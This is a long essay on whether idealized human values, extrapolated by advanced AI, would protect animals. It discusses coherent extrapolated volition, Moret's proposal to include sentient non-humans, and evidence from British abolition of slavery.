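# What the history of animal treatment predicts about a future shaped by human values

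## The question, its terms and the competing predictions

People keep animals for food, clothing, research, work and company, and they decide how nearly all of these animals live and die. They have always made these decisions under constraints. Feed and labor cost money, substitutes for meat were poor or absent, and few people had the time or knowledge to examine what they were doing. Advanced artificial intelligence could loosen all of these constraints within a short time. If it stays under human control, people will have far more power to get what they want, and what happens to animals will depend on what that is. The evidence about what people want for animals conflicts, because many people say that cruelty to animals is wrong but live in societies that created factory farming.

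AI on that scale is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* gives the definition that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy adopted. That definition also uses the agricultural revolution as a benchmark, and it specifies the AI's effects on the world but not how the AI works.

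The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts for their own sake. Speciesism, a word that Richard Ryder coined in 1970, means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, call the view that only human interests matter a radical form of speciesism. They point out that a milder form, which gives an animal's interest less weight than a human's equally strong interest, still obliges people to take animals into account. For example, someone could discount a hen's suffering by nine-tenths and still judge that it outweighs saving a few cents on an egg.

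Idealized values are the values people would hold if they knew more, reasoned better and had time to reflect. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI act on these values where different people's agree, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can revise those values.

### Four meanings of "human values"

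People who expect AI to serve human values may mean what people say, what they buy, what they vote for, or what they would endorse after reflection. A shopper might tell a pollster that cages for hens are cruel, buy the cheapest eggs, which come from caged hens, and then vote for a state ban on cages. Nobody, including her, knows what she would think after a year of reading about hens, visiting farms and arguing with people who disagree with her.

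If a capable AI followed her purchases, it would find her still cheaper eggs, and some farmer would pack the hens more tightly to supply them. If it followed her stated opinion, it would reject eggs from caged hens, and she would pay the difference. An AI that carried out her vote would end cages on every farm in the state, whatever other shoppers preferred, but would do nothing for the chicken she ate at dinner, because the ballot did not cover it. Her reflective judgment could lead her to give up eggs altogether, or to go back to buying eggs from caged hens if she came to think that hens matter less than she had assumed.

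A shopper who buys eggs from caged hens but votes to ban cages is not necessarily a hypocrite. One carton makes almost no difference to any farm, so even if she badly wants the cages gone, she has little reason to pay extra alone. A ban would bind everybody, so she would pay more only if her neighbors did too. Her purchase is therefore not necessarily a better guide to her values than her vote, even though she spends her own money on it.

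Ignorance also accounts for some of the gap. Sentience Institute's *99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, study shows* (2019) cites a 2017 poll in which 75 percent of US adults believed they usually buy humane products, although only about 1 percent of the country's farmed animals live outside factory farms. Unless these buyers define "humane" very loosely, most of them are wrong about what they buy. Better information might change what mistaken buyers do, but it wouldn't affect indifferent ones, and nobody can use sales figures to distinguish the two groups.

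### The number of animals

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses data from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That was 1.85 percent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent. The FAO data omit animals that die of disease or accident before slaughter, as Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* notes, and record fish only by weight. Fishcount estimates from the tonnage that 133 billion farmed fish (range 86 to 181 billion) and 630 billion farmed crustaceans (range 310 to 950 billion) were killed in 2022.

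Most of these animals live in factory farms, which raise them in dense confinement at industrial scale to lower the cost of meat, eggs or milk. The boundary is loose, since US officials classify farms by how many animals they hold and whether they confine them for at least 45 days a year. As Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) points out, officials do not measure the space each animal gets. In *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, Anthis and Anthis estimate that 74 percent of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish worldwide were in factory farms in 2019. They warn that the figure for land animals relies heavily on an older source with unclear methods, so it is best read as "a large majority".

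Wild animals are far more numerous than farmed animals. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) estimate that the soil alone holds about ten billion billion arthropods, nearly all of them mites and springtails. That is roughly a hundred million for every land animal slaughtered in a year. Whether springtails feel anything is an open question, but the fate of wild animals could matter more than farming in a future where humans remake whole ecosystems or carry them to other planets, which is a risk Horta and Rozas take seriously.

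### Four predictions

The most hopeful prediction is that reflection protects animals. Most people already believe that it is wrong to torture a dog. Given better information, more time and AI advisers that reason well, they would notice that the same reasons apply to pigs, and act on it. In *What could AI mean for animals?*, Lewis Bollard attributes a version of this view to optimists, who expect rational AIs to lead people to apply their existing moral intuitions consistently. If this is right, history should contain reforms that people adopted after argument, at real sacrifice to themselves, and kept when the sacrifice grew. People who have thought longest about animals should treat them better than others do. Treatment should also improve along with opinion, which is the hardest of these to find. In *AGI & Animals*, an online debate held in March 2026, Erich Grunewald argued that human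 values toward animals have improved and that pets and working animals probably live better than they used to, but that the harm done through factory farming has outweighed the gain.

A second hope is that abundance will protect animals even if people don't come to care more about them. On this view, people farm animals harshly because gentler treatment costs more, and they will have no reason to continue once AI has made everyone rich and substitutes cheap. Much of the hope rests on cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells without raising and slaughtering an animal. If the view is right, people in the past should have dropped a use of animals soon after a cheaper alternative became available, as farmers did when they replaced plow oxen with tractors. Countries should also treat animals better as they grow richer.

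The forum essay *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* disputes the claim that abundance will lead to protection for animals. The robots and biological knowledge that would make cultivated meat cheap would make ordinary meat cheap too. Cultivated meat has a theoretical advantage, because animals use some of their feed to grow bones and to think, which produces no meat. But the advantage is small for shrimp, because farmers need less than two kilograms of feed for each kilogram of shrimp. And once both products cost next to nothing, the price stops mattering. A person with a millionaire's income, choosing between a year of animal meat for $10 and a year of cultivated meat for $10.25, will eat whichever she likes better. The essay concedes that wealth could pay for gentler farms, since good treatment would cost a tiny part of anyone's income. Bollard is more skeptical of the argument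 from wealth, writing that the world could already afford to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to.

A closely related prediction is that economic convenience, meaning the cost, habit and profit that favor using animals, decides how they are treated, whatever people say they value. Horta and Rozas attribute the harm to disregard rather than malice, since animals suffer as a result of humans using them as resources for their own benefit. They see no reason why technology should reverse the pattern, and cite the growth of invertebrate farming as a sign that it is still spreading to new species. On this prediction, reformers win where protection is cheap and lose where it is expensive, and people use more animals as they can afford more. The record of farm technology fits so far. Bollard observes that the meat industry quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanized slaughter, which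 raise output. It has mostly passed over immunocastration, a vaccine that replaces surgical castration of piglets, and in-ovo sexing, which lets hatcheries identify male chicks in the egg instead of killing them after they hatch. These are only a few technologies, however, and someone who expects abundance to protect animals could reply that the humane methods were too expensive.

That reply shows that the abundance and convenience predictions both assume price affects behavior more than principle does. They differ on what people do once cruelty no longer saves them money. The most useful cases for comparing them are therefore those in which a humane alternative came to cost about the same and people either switched or didn't.

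The remaining prediction is that present practice becomes locked in, because laws, institutions and AI systems that embody today's attitudes gain a hold on the future before moral reflection has caught up. Historical evidence for this would include long delays between a change of opinion and a change of practice, industries and rules that outlived the reasons for them, and technologies that spread faster than attitudes shifted. Bollard is unsure that AI will lock in anything, good or bad, so long as humans remain in control. Of the four predictions, this one depends least on a view of human nature. People might be quite capable of protecting animals on reflection but never get the chance, and if convenience has governed how they treat animals until now, the practices locked in would be those based on convenience.

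### What the historical record can and cannot show

All four predictions can be tested because they make claims about the past. But the test is weak, and some of its weaknesses are easy to overlook.

There are few historical cases to compare, and fewer still are independent of each other. Many countries abolished slavery, which is the favorite comparison, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that a good number of them acted under pressure from Britain. The essay gives another example: the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Someone who compared only Mormon views before 1890 with those of today might attribute the change to moral reflection, though it began with coercion.

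Hindsight also distorts the choice of cases. Writers who list examples of moral progress know how each one ended, and they judge the endings by values that the same history gave them. Forethought argues that it is trivially true that values have moved toward modern ones. Such lists rarely include failed causes or moral decline. A list of only abolition, votes for women and civil rights would leave out the period's largest change in the treatment of animals, the rise of factory farming, which did not exist in 1900.

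Past moral progress may not predict future progress. Forethought offers several explanations of why values have converged over the last two centuries. Liberal values may have spread by luck, because the countries that held them industrialized first and won the major wars. They may suit an economy that depends on educated workers, in which case their advantage could vanish once human labor loses its economic value. Or trade and the fear of war may have rewarded conformity. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect further progress after advanced AI. Even if past progress had a dependable cause, it may not help animals, because many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and organizing, which animals cannot do.

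*The future will be weirder than that*, a 2026 essay addressed to animal advocates, goes further and argues that transformative AI and factory farming could not coexist. It claims that an AI able to replace human judgment in every domain would end the economic and political conditions that sustain factory farms, so it is a mistake to assume that today's farm lobby would exist in that world. This is a strong objection to simply extending current slaughter figures into the future, but it is weaker as reassurance. Without factory farms, there would still be wild animals, laboratory animals, and perhaps the new kinds of animal that Horta and Rozas think synthetic biology could produce, and somebody would still have to decide whether their interests count.

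History can rule out the strongest versions of each prediction. A single lasting reform that required great sacrifice refutes the claim that people always choose convenience. The claim that wealth and education are enough to protect animals fails if even one rich, well-educated country expanded its factory farms. Neither case gives a probability for what people will do with powers they have never had. Cases deserve more weight the more closely they resemble the future situation, especially those in which protection required sacrifice and the beings who needed it could not speak for themselves.

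## The philosophical case that idealized human values would protect animals

Nobody can observe what people would value after unlimited reflection, so the case that these values would protect animals rests on argument. Much of that argument concerns coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because Yudkowsky described this form of reflection in enough detail for people to dispute where it would lead.

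### How extrapolation is meant to work

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man named Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so an AI that gave him box A would obey him without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

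CEV applies the same correction to everyone and to much harder questions. The AI would model each person's mind in enough detail to predict how their wishes would change if they knew more and had more time and ability to think. It would make these changes to the model rather than to the person, and wishes based on false beliefs would drop out. The AI would also consider what kind of person each of them wants to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, his volition does not include the murder. Finally, the AI would model people growing up and arguing together, since nobody forms values alone.

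Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would model only the minds of humans alive at the time. Chimpanzees would have no say at the start, though he would let the extrapolated majority decide whether to make them citizens later.

People will still disagree after all this, and the AI is supposed to act only where their extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted agreement to depend on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, and preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a rogue machine from killing them, but they would not agree on pizza toppings, so the AI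 should prevent the killing and let people choose their own pizza. Much then depends on whether people's extrapolated wishes about pork would agree, as their wishes about being killed do, or conflict, as their wishes about toppings do. If they conflict, the AI does nothing and farmers continue to raise pigs for meat.

Yudkowsky expected reflection to produce moral shocks. He listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the modern practices that people might one day see as they now see slavery. He also listed sending children to school, so he was illustrating a possibility, not predicting what the AI would find.

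### The argument from consistency

The best-known argument that reflection should lead people to protect animals comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). It starts from the principle of equal consideration, which holds that similar interests deserve similar weight. Pain is bad because of how it feels, and that doesn't depend on the species of the one feeling it. So if a pig and a person suffer equally, their suffering counts equally. Singer does not conclude that people must treat pigs and humans alike, because some of their interests differ. Humans have an interest in voting, for example, and pigs do not.

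Infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't reason, talk or make agreements, yet almost nobody thinks it acceptable to confine and kill them for food. This is a problem for the usual reply that humans count for more because they have these abilities. If lacking them doesn't justify treating a disabled human that way, it can't justify treating a pig that way either. Someone whose reasoning an AI had corrected would notice the conflict and, according to the argument, resolve it in the pig's favor.

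The last step is the weak one, because a person whose beliefs contradict each other must give one up, but logic alone doesn't determine which. She could start caring about pigs, or she could decide that severely disabled humans matter less than she had thought. She could also say that belonging to the human species matters in itself, much as parents think it matters that a child is theirs. Singer considers this view arbitrary, but it isn't contradictory, so an AI that only corrected errors of logic would leave it in place.

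The case against caging hens doesn't require accepting all of Singer's argument, though. Even if a hen's suffering counts for much less than a human's, it can outweigh saving a few cents on eggs. A person who approves of cages therefore has to give the hen's suffering almost no weight, and far fewer people would defend that view once they had thought about it.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that the argument can persuade some people who listen carefully. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib, recalls a long debate about animal ethics with the philosopher Michael Huemer. Neither convinced the other, but at least two people Caplan knew told him that Huemer had changed their minds. Nobody ever told Caplan that he had changed theirs, and he admits the difference made him suspect he was wrong. This is encouraging for animals, but two reports of changed opinions are very little evidence,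 and only experiments can show how often such arguments change behavior.

### Facts about animal minds

A different argument needs no new moral principle, because most people already think that suffering is bad. If they harm animals partly because they underestimate what animals feel, correcting that mistake should be enough to change what they want, just as learning where the diamond is changes what Fred wants.

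Scientific opinion has shifted in a way that helps this argument. *An emerging new picture of animal consciousness* (2024) reports that 88 researchers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. The signatories agree that there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They also agree that it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect these animals.

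But it isn't clear how many people need the correction. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, doubts that animal consciousness was ever very controversial outside science, since in his experience people don't seriously question their pets' sentience, even when the pet is a fish or a tarantula. Someone who already believes pigs feel pain and eats bacon anyway won't change her mind on hearing that scientists agree. Better knowledge could do more for shrimp and insects, whose minds people think about less. It could also do more where people have false beliefs about farms, as most buyers of supposedly humane meat seem to.

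Yudkowsky's own view complicates this argument, because he doubts that most animals are conscious. Commenters on the 2026 essay *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* say he thinks experience requires a self, and a self requires a brain that can represent itself. On this account, most animals never develop this ability, and humans develop it only in infancy, perhaps at around 18 months. An injured animal may therefore cry out and pull back its paw without feeling anything. According to one commenter, he admits that each step is speculative but will keep the view until someone shows him a better theory, and he has said he hopes he is right, because the world would be hellish if he were wrong.

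So the man who proposed CEV has thought about minds for decades, agrees that suffering is bad, and still gives chickens little or no moral weight. Singer's comparison with infants doesn't show that his view of consciousness is inconsistent, because he applies the same test to babies.

A defender of the argument could answer that CEV exists to fix this kind of error. If chickens do feel pain, a better-informed Yudkowsky would care about them. This answer assumes that more knowledge would settle the question, and it may not. The blog post *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren’t Conscious and I Know Why* traces his view to a merging of two things that philosophers usually separate. Phenomenal consciousness means that there is something it is like to be in a given state, while access consciousness means that information is available for reasoning and report. Two people could know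 everything about a chicken's brain and still disagree about whether pain that the chicken cannot reflect on is really pain, or whether it matters, so extrapolation might not resolve their disagreement.

### When only a few people care

Idealized human values might protect animals even if most people don't care about them. Arbital argues that vegans and animal-rights activists need not seize control of a CEV algorithm for it to protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence had met their needs. Even a small group that strongly objects should therefore be able to prevent that harm. This argument draws on Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model" for handling conflicts between ethical theories, in which each theory has limited influence and can use much of it on the decision that matters most under that theory.

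The conclusion that idealized human values would protect animals depends on four assumptions: protecting animals becomes nearly free, some people still care strongly about animals after reflection, almost nobody wants animals to suffer for its own sake, and the procedure for combining people's wishes gives more weight to stronger ones.

*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* defends the assumption about cost with a simple comparison between meat and furniture. It argues that it would be surprising if the best way to make a chair involved a chair that could suffer, and only slightly less surprising if the best way to make meat involved an animal that could suffer. The essay expresses the same hope that people will give up factory farms once they can have meat without them, but others, as we have seen, expect animal meat to become just as cheap and people to keep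 preferring it.

Suppose they do, and 99 people in 100 slightly prefer meat from animals while one objects to it. If the AI adds up the strength of everyone's wishes, the objector wins if she cares more than 99 times as much as each of the others. She could plausibly care that much, because they would lose a faint difference in flavor, while she believes the practice tortures billions of animals.

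The same reasoning applies to money. In *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought expect the people who direct a society with advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. If the economy were a million times the size of today's, and people who care about animals controlled 1 percent of the resources, their share would be worth 10,000 of today's world economies. If replacing every factory farm cost 1 percent of today's economy each year, they would need only a millionth of their share. They wouldn't have to be especially generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires now give away about 6 percent of the income their wealth could earn. If the people who care about animals spent 6 percent of their resources on them, that would be 60,000 times the amount needed.

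But this calculation keeps the number of animals fixed. If people used a million times as many animals in an economy a million times larger, protecting them all at the same cost per animal would take the minority's entire 1 percent. Spending 6 percent of that share would protect only 6 percent of the animals. Wealth makes protection affordable only if the use of animals grows more slowly than the economy, or if technology makes each animal cheaper to protect. Both could happen, but wealth doesn't guarantee either.

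People who can pay to protect animals may also fail to protect them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people with different values could gain a great deal by trading. Someone who cares about animals might pay a retailer to discount alternatives to animal products, for instance, and superintelligent AI could make such contracts binding. But they also describe how caring about animals could put those animals in danger by attracting extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources.

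In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky acknowledged a related problem with Bostrom's original proposal and credited Thomas Cederborg with spotting it. Under that proposal, everyone negotiates knowing that a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1 percent of people truly want to create a hell for everybody else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as an ordinary person's ideal future would be good. If the ideal future is worth 1 to everyone else, the lottery's expected value to them is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to give the cruel minority all the resources in exchange for doing no harm, which would be worth 0. Yudkowsky concluded that negotiations shouldn't start from this lottery. A procedure that gives power to a few people who care intensely about animals has to avoid giving it to a few who intensely want something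 terrible.

Yudkowsky's 2004 text is also less reassuring about minorities than the later page. In it, he imagines that only 20 percent of people turn out to be kind after extrapolation. The rest might pass a rule allowing anyone with enough computing power to create innocent sentient beings and torture them. The majority would lose nothing by this, so the rule would pass despite the minority's objections. He called this "a real possibility" and opposed rigging the procedure to exclude it, although he considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and refuse it. He had also become unsure whether the AI's starting instructions should include the rule that lets a strong minority counter a weak majority, and without some such rule, a minority's concern for other beings would not protect them.

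One commenter on the 2026 essay thinks the "some people care" argument is probably correct but the stakes are too high to rely on it. That assessment seems about right for farmed animals, if good substitutes arrive and people aren't strongly attached to the original products. It is much less convincing for uses of animals, or of other sentient beings, that grow with the economy.

### Giving animals a place in the extrapolation

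Even when CEV works as intended, it protects animals only as much as humans turn out to want. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects that this leaves animals' interests to chance. He asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built it, or only those of men. Men might give women's interests full weight after enough reflection, but hardly anyone would accept the arrangement, because they also might not. Moret thinks animals are in a worse position than women would be, since people tend to care more about those who resemble them. He adds that past treatment should count too. A men-only extrapolation would look even more dangerous if men had spent centuries confining and killing women for trivial benefits, as humans have done to animals.

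Moret proposes instead that the AI extrapolate the wishes of every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient. The AI would model a squirrel's mind and then add knowledge and reasoning ability to the model, as it would for a person. It would include future animals and digital minds only once they existed. He warns against counting them earlier, because the AI could then make its task easier by creating huge numbers of minds that are easy to satisfy.

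This could go badly for humans. Moret reports Yudkowsky's concern that animals' extrapolated wishes may differ so much from ours that we would dislike the result. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* describes a scenario in which anglerfish fill galaxies with female pheromones and then dissolve their own brains, and notes that resources spent on animals' goals can't be used for human ones. In a discussion of *Moral Alignment*, one participant fears an AI that cares so much about shrimp that it wants to eliminate humans, and another replies that it should weigh the needs and capacities of all beings fairly. But agreeing on fair weights could be very hard. The soil alone holds more than a billion arthropods for every living person, so if springtails have a non-negligible chance of being sentient, giving each even a tiny weight could leave humans with almost no influence.

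Moret answers a narrower version of the objection, that predators might want violence. He says that their victims would be in the extrapolation too, and that the desire to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest a sentient being can have. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of mass suffering, but it doesn't address the fear that animals would decide what the future is for because they outnumber humans. Moret's response to that fear relies partly on expecting extrapolated minds to hold more reasonable ethical views than present ones.

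If extrapolation makes even a squirrel reasonable and considerate, it ought to do the same for humans, which makes including the squirrel less necessary. If it doesn't make squirrels considerate, giving them power is risky. Moret's proposal still has one advantage, which is that a squirrel in the extrapolation would object to its own suffering even if it weren't considerate, while under CEV its protection depends entirely on human good will.

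Yudkowsky also considers it unfair to build in animals' interests over the objections of people who do not want them included. Moret replies that the same reasoning could once have excluded powerless humans. Still, he is unsure whether anyone should attempt his version in practice, because people who favor a human-only extrapolation might react in ways that leave animals worse off. An attempt that narrowly failed could also turn out worse than a more modest plan. For example, an AI that valued digital minds but failed to detect their suffering might create enormous numbers of miserable ones.

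### Whether reflection leads to one place

The argument so far assumes that "what people would want after reflection" has a single answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that different ways of idealizing a person yield different values. Imagine someone who loves her dog and eats pork. If she reflects by trusting her feelings about the dog and extending them to similar animals, she will probably stop eating pigs. If she starts from her confidence that eating pork is fine, she may decide that her love for the dog is a personal attachment, like her love for her house, and not evidence of what we owe animals. She could reach either conclusion while knowing all the facts and making no logical mistakes.

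MacAskill and Moorhouse use this in a general case against expecting people to converge. They compare present moral agreement to people who have each walked ten meters from the same spot. These people must be close together, but after 100 miles, small differences in direction will have taken them far apart. People would have to choose how much to trust their intuitions, how much to value simple principles, and how far from their current views they were willing to go. If there are no moral facts independent of what people want, they need not make the same choices. If there are such facts, the truth may be so strange that people don't want to act on it once they learn it, or avoid learning it at all.

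MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that most people want this kind of reflection. A woman buying her partner a birthday present may suspect that years of studying ethics would persuade her to spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present. Others might let an AI adviser question anything except a few fixed commitments. One such commitment they mention is an overwhelming concern for biological humans, which would settle how much animals matter before reflection began.

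MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is a better reason to doubt that reflection would produce an ideal future for animals than to doubt that it would end factory farming. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold, which would require agreement on matters as fine as which experiences are best. Opposing battery cages requires much less agreement, because people could disagree widely about the best possible life for a hen and still all reject the cage.

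Jacy Reese Anthis, co-founder of the Sentience Institute, reached a similarly divided view before the recent advances in AI. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018), he put the chance that the moral circle never reaches all sentient beings at roughly 5 to 30 percent, an estimate he called very intuitive and declined to justify. He expected powerful beings in the far future to care about elephants and chimpanzees, and thought factory farming of biological animals would probably disappear because it is inefficient. He was concerned about small or strange minds, such as a sentient program that mines asteroids and has no face to show distress. People might use such minds for labor, experiments or entertainment, or threaten to torture them to pressure a rival who cares about them.

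Anthis saw one reason for hope in never having heard anyone say that they liked to keep their moral circle small. This suggested to him that most people exclude animals casually and would not mind changing. Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, recalls being reasonably confident a decade earlier that extrapolated human values would include the welfare of all sentient beings, but says he no longer knows what to think. Anthis questioned such confidence in a note on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects reflection to lead humanity to good values in the long run. Anthis suggested that concern for all sentient beings might be less likely to emerge than values that cooperation encourages, because people have a practical reason to respect those who can help or harm them, and most animals can do little of either.

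## The abolition of slavery as a comparison, and where it breaks down

British abolition is the usual counterexample to the suspicion that people respect only those who can help or harm them. In the 1780s Britain was the world's leading slave trader, and its Caribbean colonies depended on slave labor. Within fifty years Parliament had banned the trade and passed a law to free most of the empire's slaves. The slaves had no vote, and few of the Britons who petitioned on their behalf had ever met them. Animal advocates hope that animal farming could be abolished in the same way. The comparison supports that hope only if Britain acted on principle and animals are in a similar enough position to benefit from the same kind of principle.

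### What Britain did

In 1787 a small group in London founded a committee to end the British slave trade. They did not try to abolish slavery itself, because they expected it to decline once planters could no longer buy new captives from Africa. Parliament soon received more petitions than ever before. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), count about 390,000 signatures in 1791 and 1792, equal to slightly less than a fifth of Britain's adult men. The House of Commons voted to abolish the trade in 1792, but the House of Lords blocked it, and the French Revolution then made every reform look dangerous to the people in power. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807.

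Slavery did not decline as the committee had hoped. In the 1820s Parliament called on the colonies to restrict whipping and give enslaved people Sundays off, but planters mostly ignored the rules. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) reports that enslaved people on Mauritius could take complaints of abuse to court, but that the courts punished more of them for bringing "false" complaints than they punished owners.

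Abolitionists began a second campaign in 1823, and Parliament passed emancipation ten years later. It paid slave owners £20 million, about 5 percent of a year's GDP, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The people they had owned got nothing, and most had to keep working without pay as "apprentices" until 1838. Meanwhile, the Royal Navy hunted slave ships sailing under other flags until 1867, when Cuba banned further imports of slaves.

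### Whether slavery had stopped paying

For a long time, most historians described abolition as a victory of philanthropy over self-interest. The historian Eric Williams rejected that view in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). According to David Brion Davis's summary in The New York Review of Books, Williams held that Britain's Caribbean colonies went into permanent decline after the American War of Independence. Planters came to rely on duties that kept foreign sugar out, which raised prices for British consumers and conflicted with the free trade that manufacturers wanted. In his account, Britain abolished slavery once it was no longer profitable. If Williams was right, abolition supports the prediction that moral change follows economic convenience, and it gives no reason to expect better treatment of animals as long as people profit from them.

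Later historians rejected this account. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide*, first published in 1977, argued that abolition was closer to suicide for an important part of the British economy. The figures that Kaufmann and Pape collect show why most historians now agree with him. British ships carried 52 percent of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805 and 1806, and both shares were rising. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. The fall alone might fit a story of decline, but the competitors' growth doesn't, because it shows that planters who could still buy captives did very well.

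In *Slavery and Anglo‐American capitalism revisited*, the economic historian Gavin Wright (2020) revives the neglected second half of Williams's thesis, the claim that British industry had once needed slavery but could manage without it by the nineteenth century. *Tawney Lecture 2019*, the lecture from which the article came, explains that slave economies bought most of the cotton goods Britain exported in the eighteenth century. After 1815, shipping became cheaper and safer, and British manufacturers found customers all over the world. In Wright's view, even cheap American cotton did not require slavery. After the American Civil War, white farmers took up the crop in large numbers, and by the 1880s the price in Liverpool had returned to its prewar level. This part of his case is still disputed. Francis, another economic historian, argues that slavery promoted the growth of American capitalism.

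The new markets Wright describes opened after 1815, so it is hard to use them to explain why Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, when the West Indies' share of British overseas trade was at its peak of 21 percent. They could more easily help to explain emancipation in 1833, since manufacturers had less to lose by then. Unlike Williams, who claimed that slavery had become unprofitable, Wright says that it was still highly profitable to the people who practiced it.

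Drescher and Wright can therefore both be right, because a practice can make its owners rich without being essential to the country's economy. Animal farming already seems inessential in this sense in wealthy countries. Anthis and Anthis put all of US agriculture, crops included, at 0.7 percent of GDP, whereas the slave trade and the plantations may have supplied 5 percent of British national income. Yet factory farming is not declining, so a practice does not end just because the national economy could do without it.

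### What Britain paid, and why

The hopeful prediction about reflection requires reforms that people adopted at real sacrifice and kept when the sacrifice grew. British abolition is probably the best example. Kaufmann and Pape call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Sugar from the British West Indies was worth about 4 percent of Britain's national income when Parliament acted against the slave trade. Over the next sixty years, they estimate, the campaign against slavery cost an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year, and about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly of disease. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national income in aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996, and Norway, the most generous, gave about 0.81 percent.

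Most of the cost was lost business. The navy, the courts and the diplomacy cost only 0.05 percent of national income a year, and compensation to slave owners another 0.09 percent. The largest items are the slave trade itself, at 0.55 percent, and exports that British firms would otherwise have sold to the West Indies, at 0.54 percent. Estimates of lost business depend on a judgment about how trade would have grown if Parliament had done nothing. The printed items add up to 1.95 percent, which matches the total only if we leave out the 0.17 percent for lost exports to West Africa, an item that may overlap with goods sold to slave traders. Even if the true cost was half the estimate, Britain still gave up more than Norway.

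It is less clear that Britons chose this cost. Abolitionist leaders usually played it down, predicting that other countries would soon follow Britain's example and that free workers would grow sugar more cheaply than slaves. They were wrong about both. But their opponents widely publicized the costs, and some supporters accepted them openly. For example, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 while saying that they expected to lose exports to Africa. When the optimistic forecasts failed, Britain put more ships on patrol, risked quarrels with France and the United States, and fought a short undeclared war against Brazil in 1850.

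The naval patrols are the hardest part of abolition to explain by self-interest, because Britain got no direct economic benefit from them. As Marginal Revolution reports, the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan found that more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery duty at the peak around 1850. Over the whole campaign, the navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, roughly as many as traders shipped from West Africa in two years of the late 1840s. Parliament voted several times on whether to end the patrols, and Gwee and Tan found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, explained the votes better than anything else. This is good evidence against a hidden economic motive, but it can't show how firmly the members who voted to continue them would have held to their principles if their voters had stopped caring.

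Consumers were less steadfast. Until 1846, import duties favored sugar from Britain's own colonies over slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil. British consumers put up with the extra cost, more than £5 million a year, for eleven years before Parliament equalized the duties. Britons then bought more slave-grown sugar, and planters in Cuba and Brazil bought more captives, while the navy kept chasing the ships that carried them. The country was behaving like a shopper who votes to ban cages for hens but still buys eggs from caged hens.

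Kaufmann and Pape also looked at what made people willing to make sacrifices for abolition, and their answer suggests that moral argument alone was not enough. By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons already thought slavery was wrong because everyone has a right to liberty, but they did nothing about it. The push for abolition came later, from Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England, such as the Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. The law kept Dissenters out of the universities and many public offices. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Anglican hierarchy as one corrupt body that persecuted Dissenting missionaries in the colonies and oppressed Dissenters at home.

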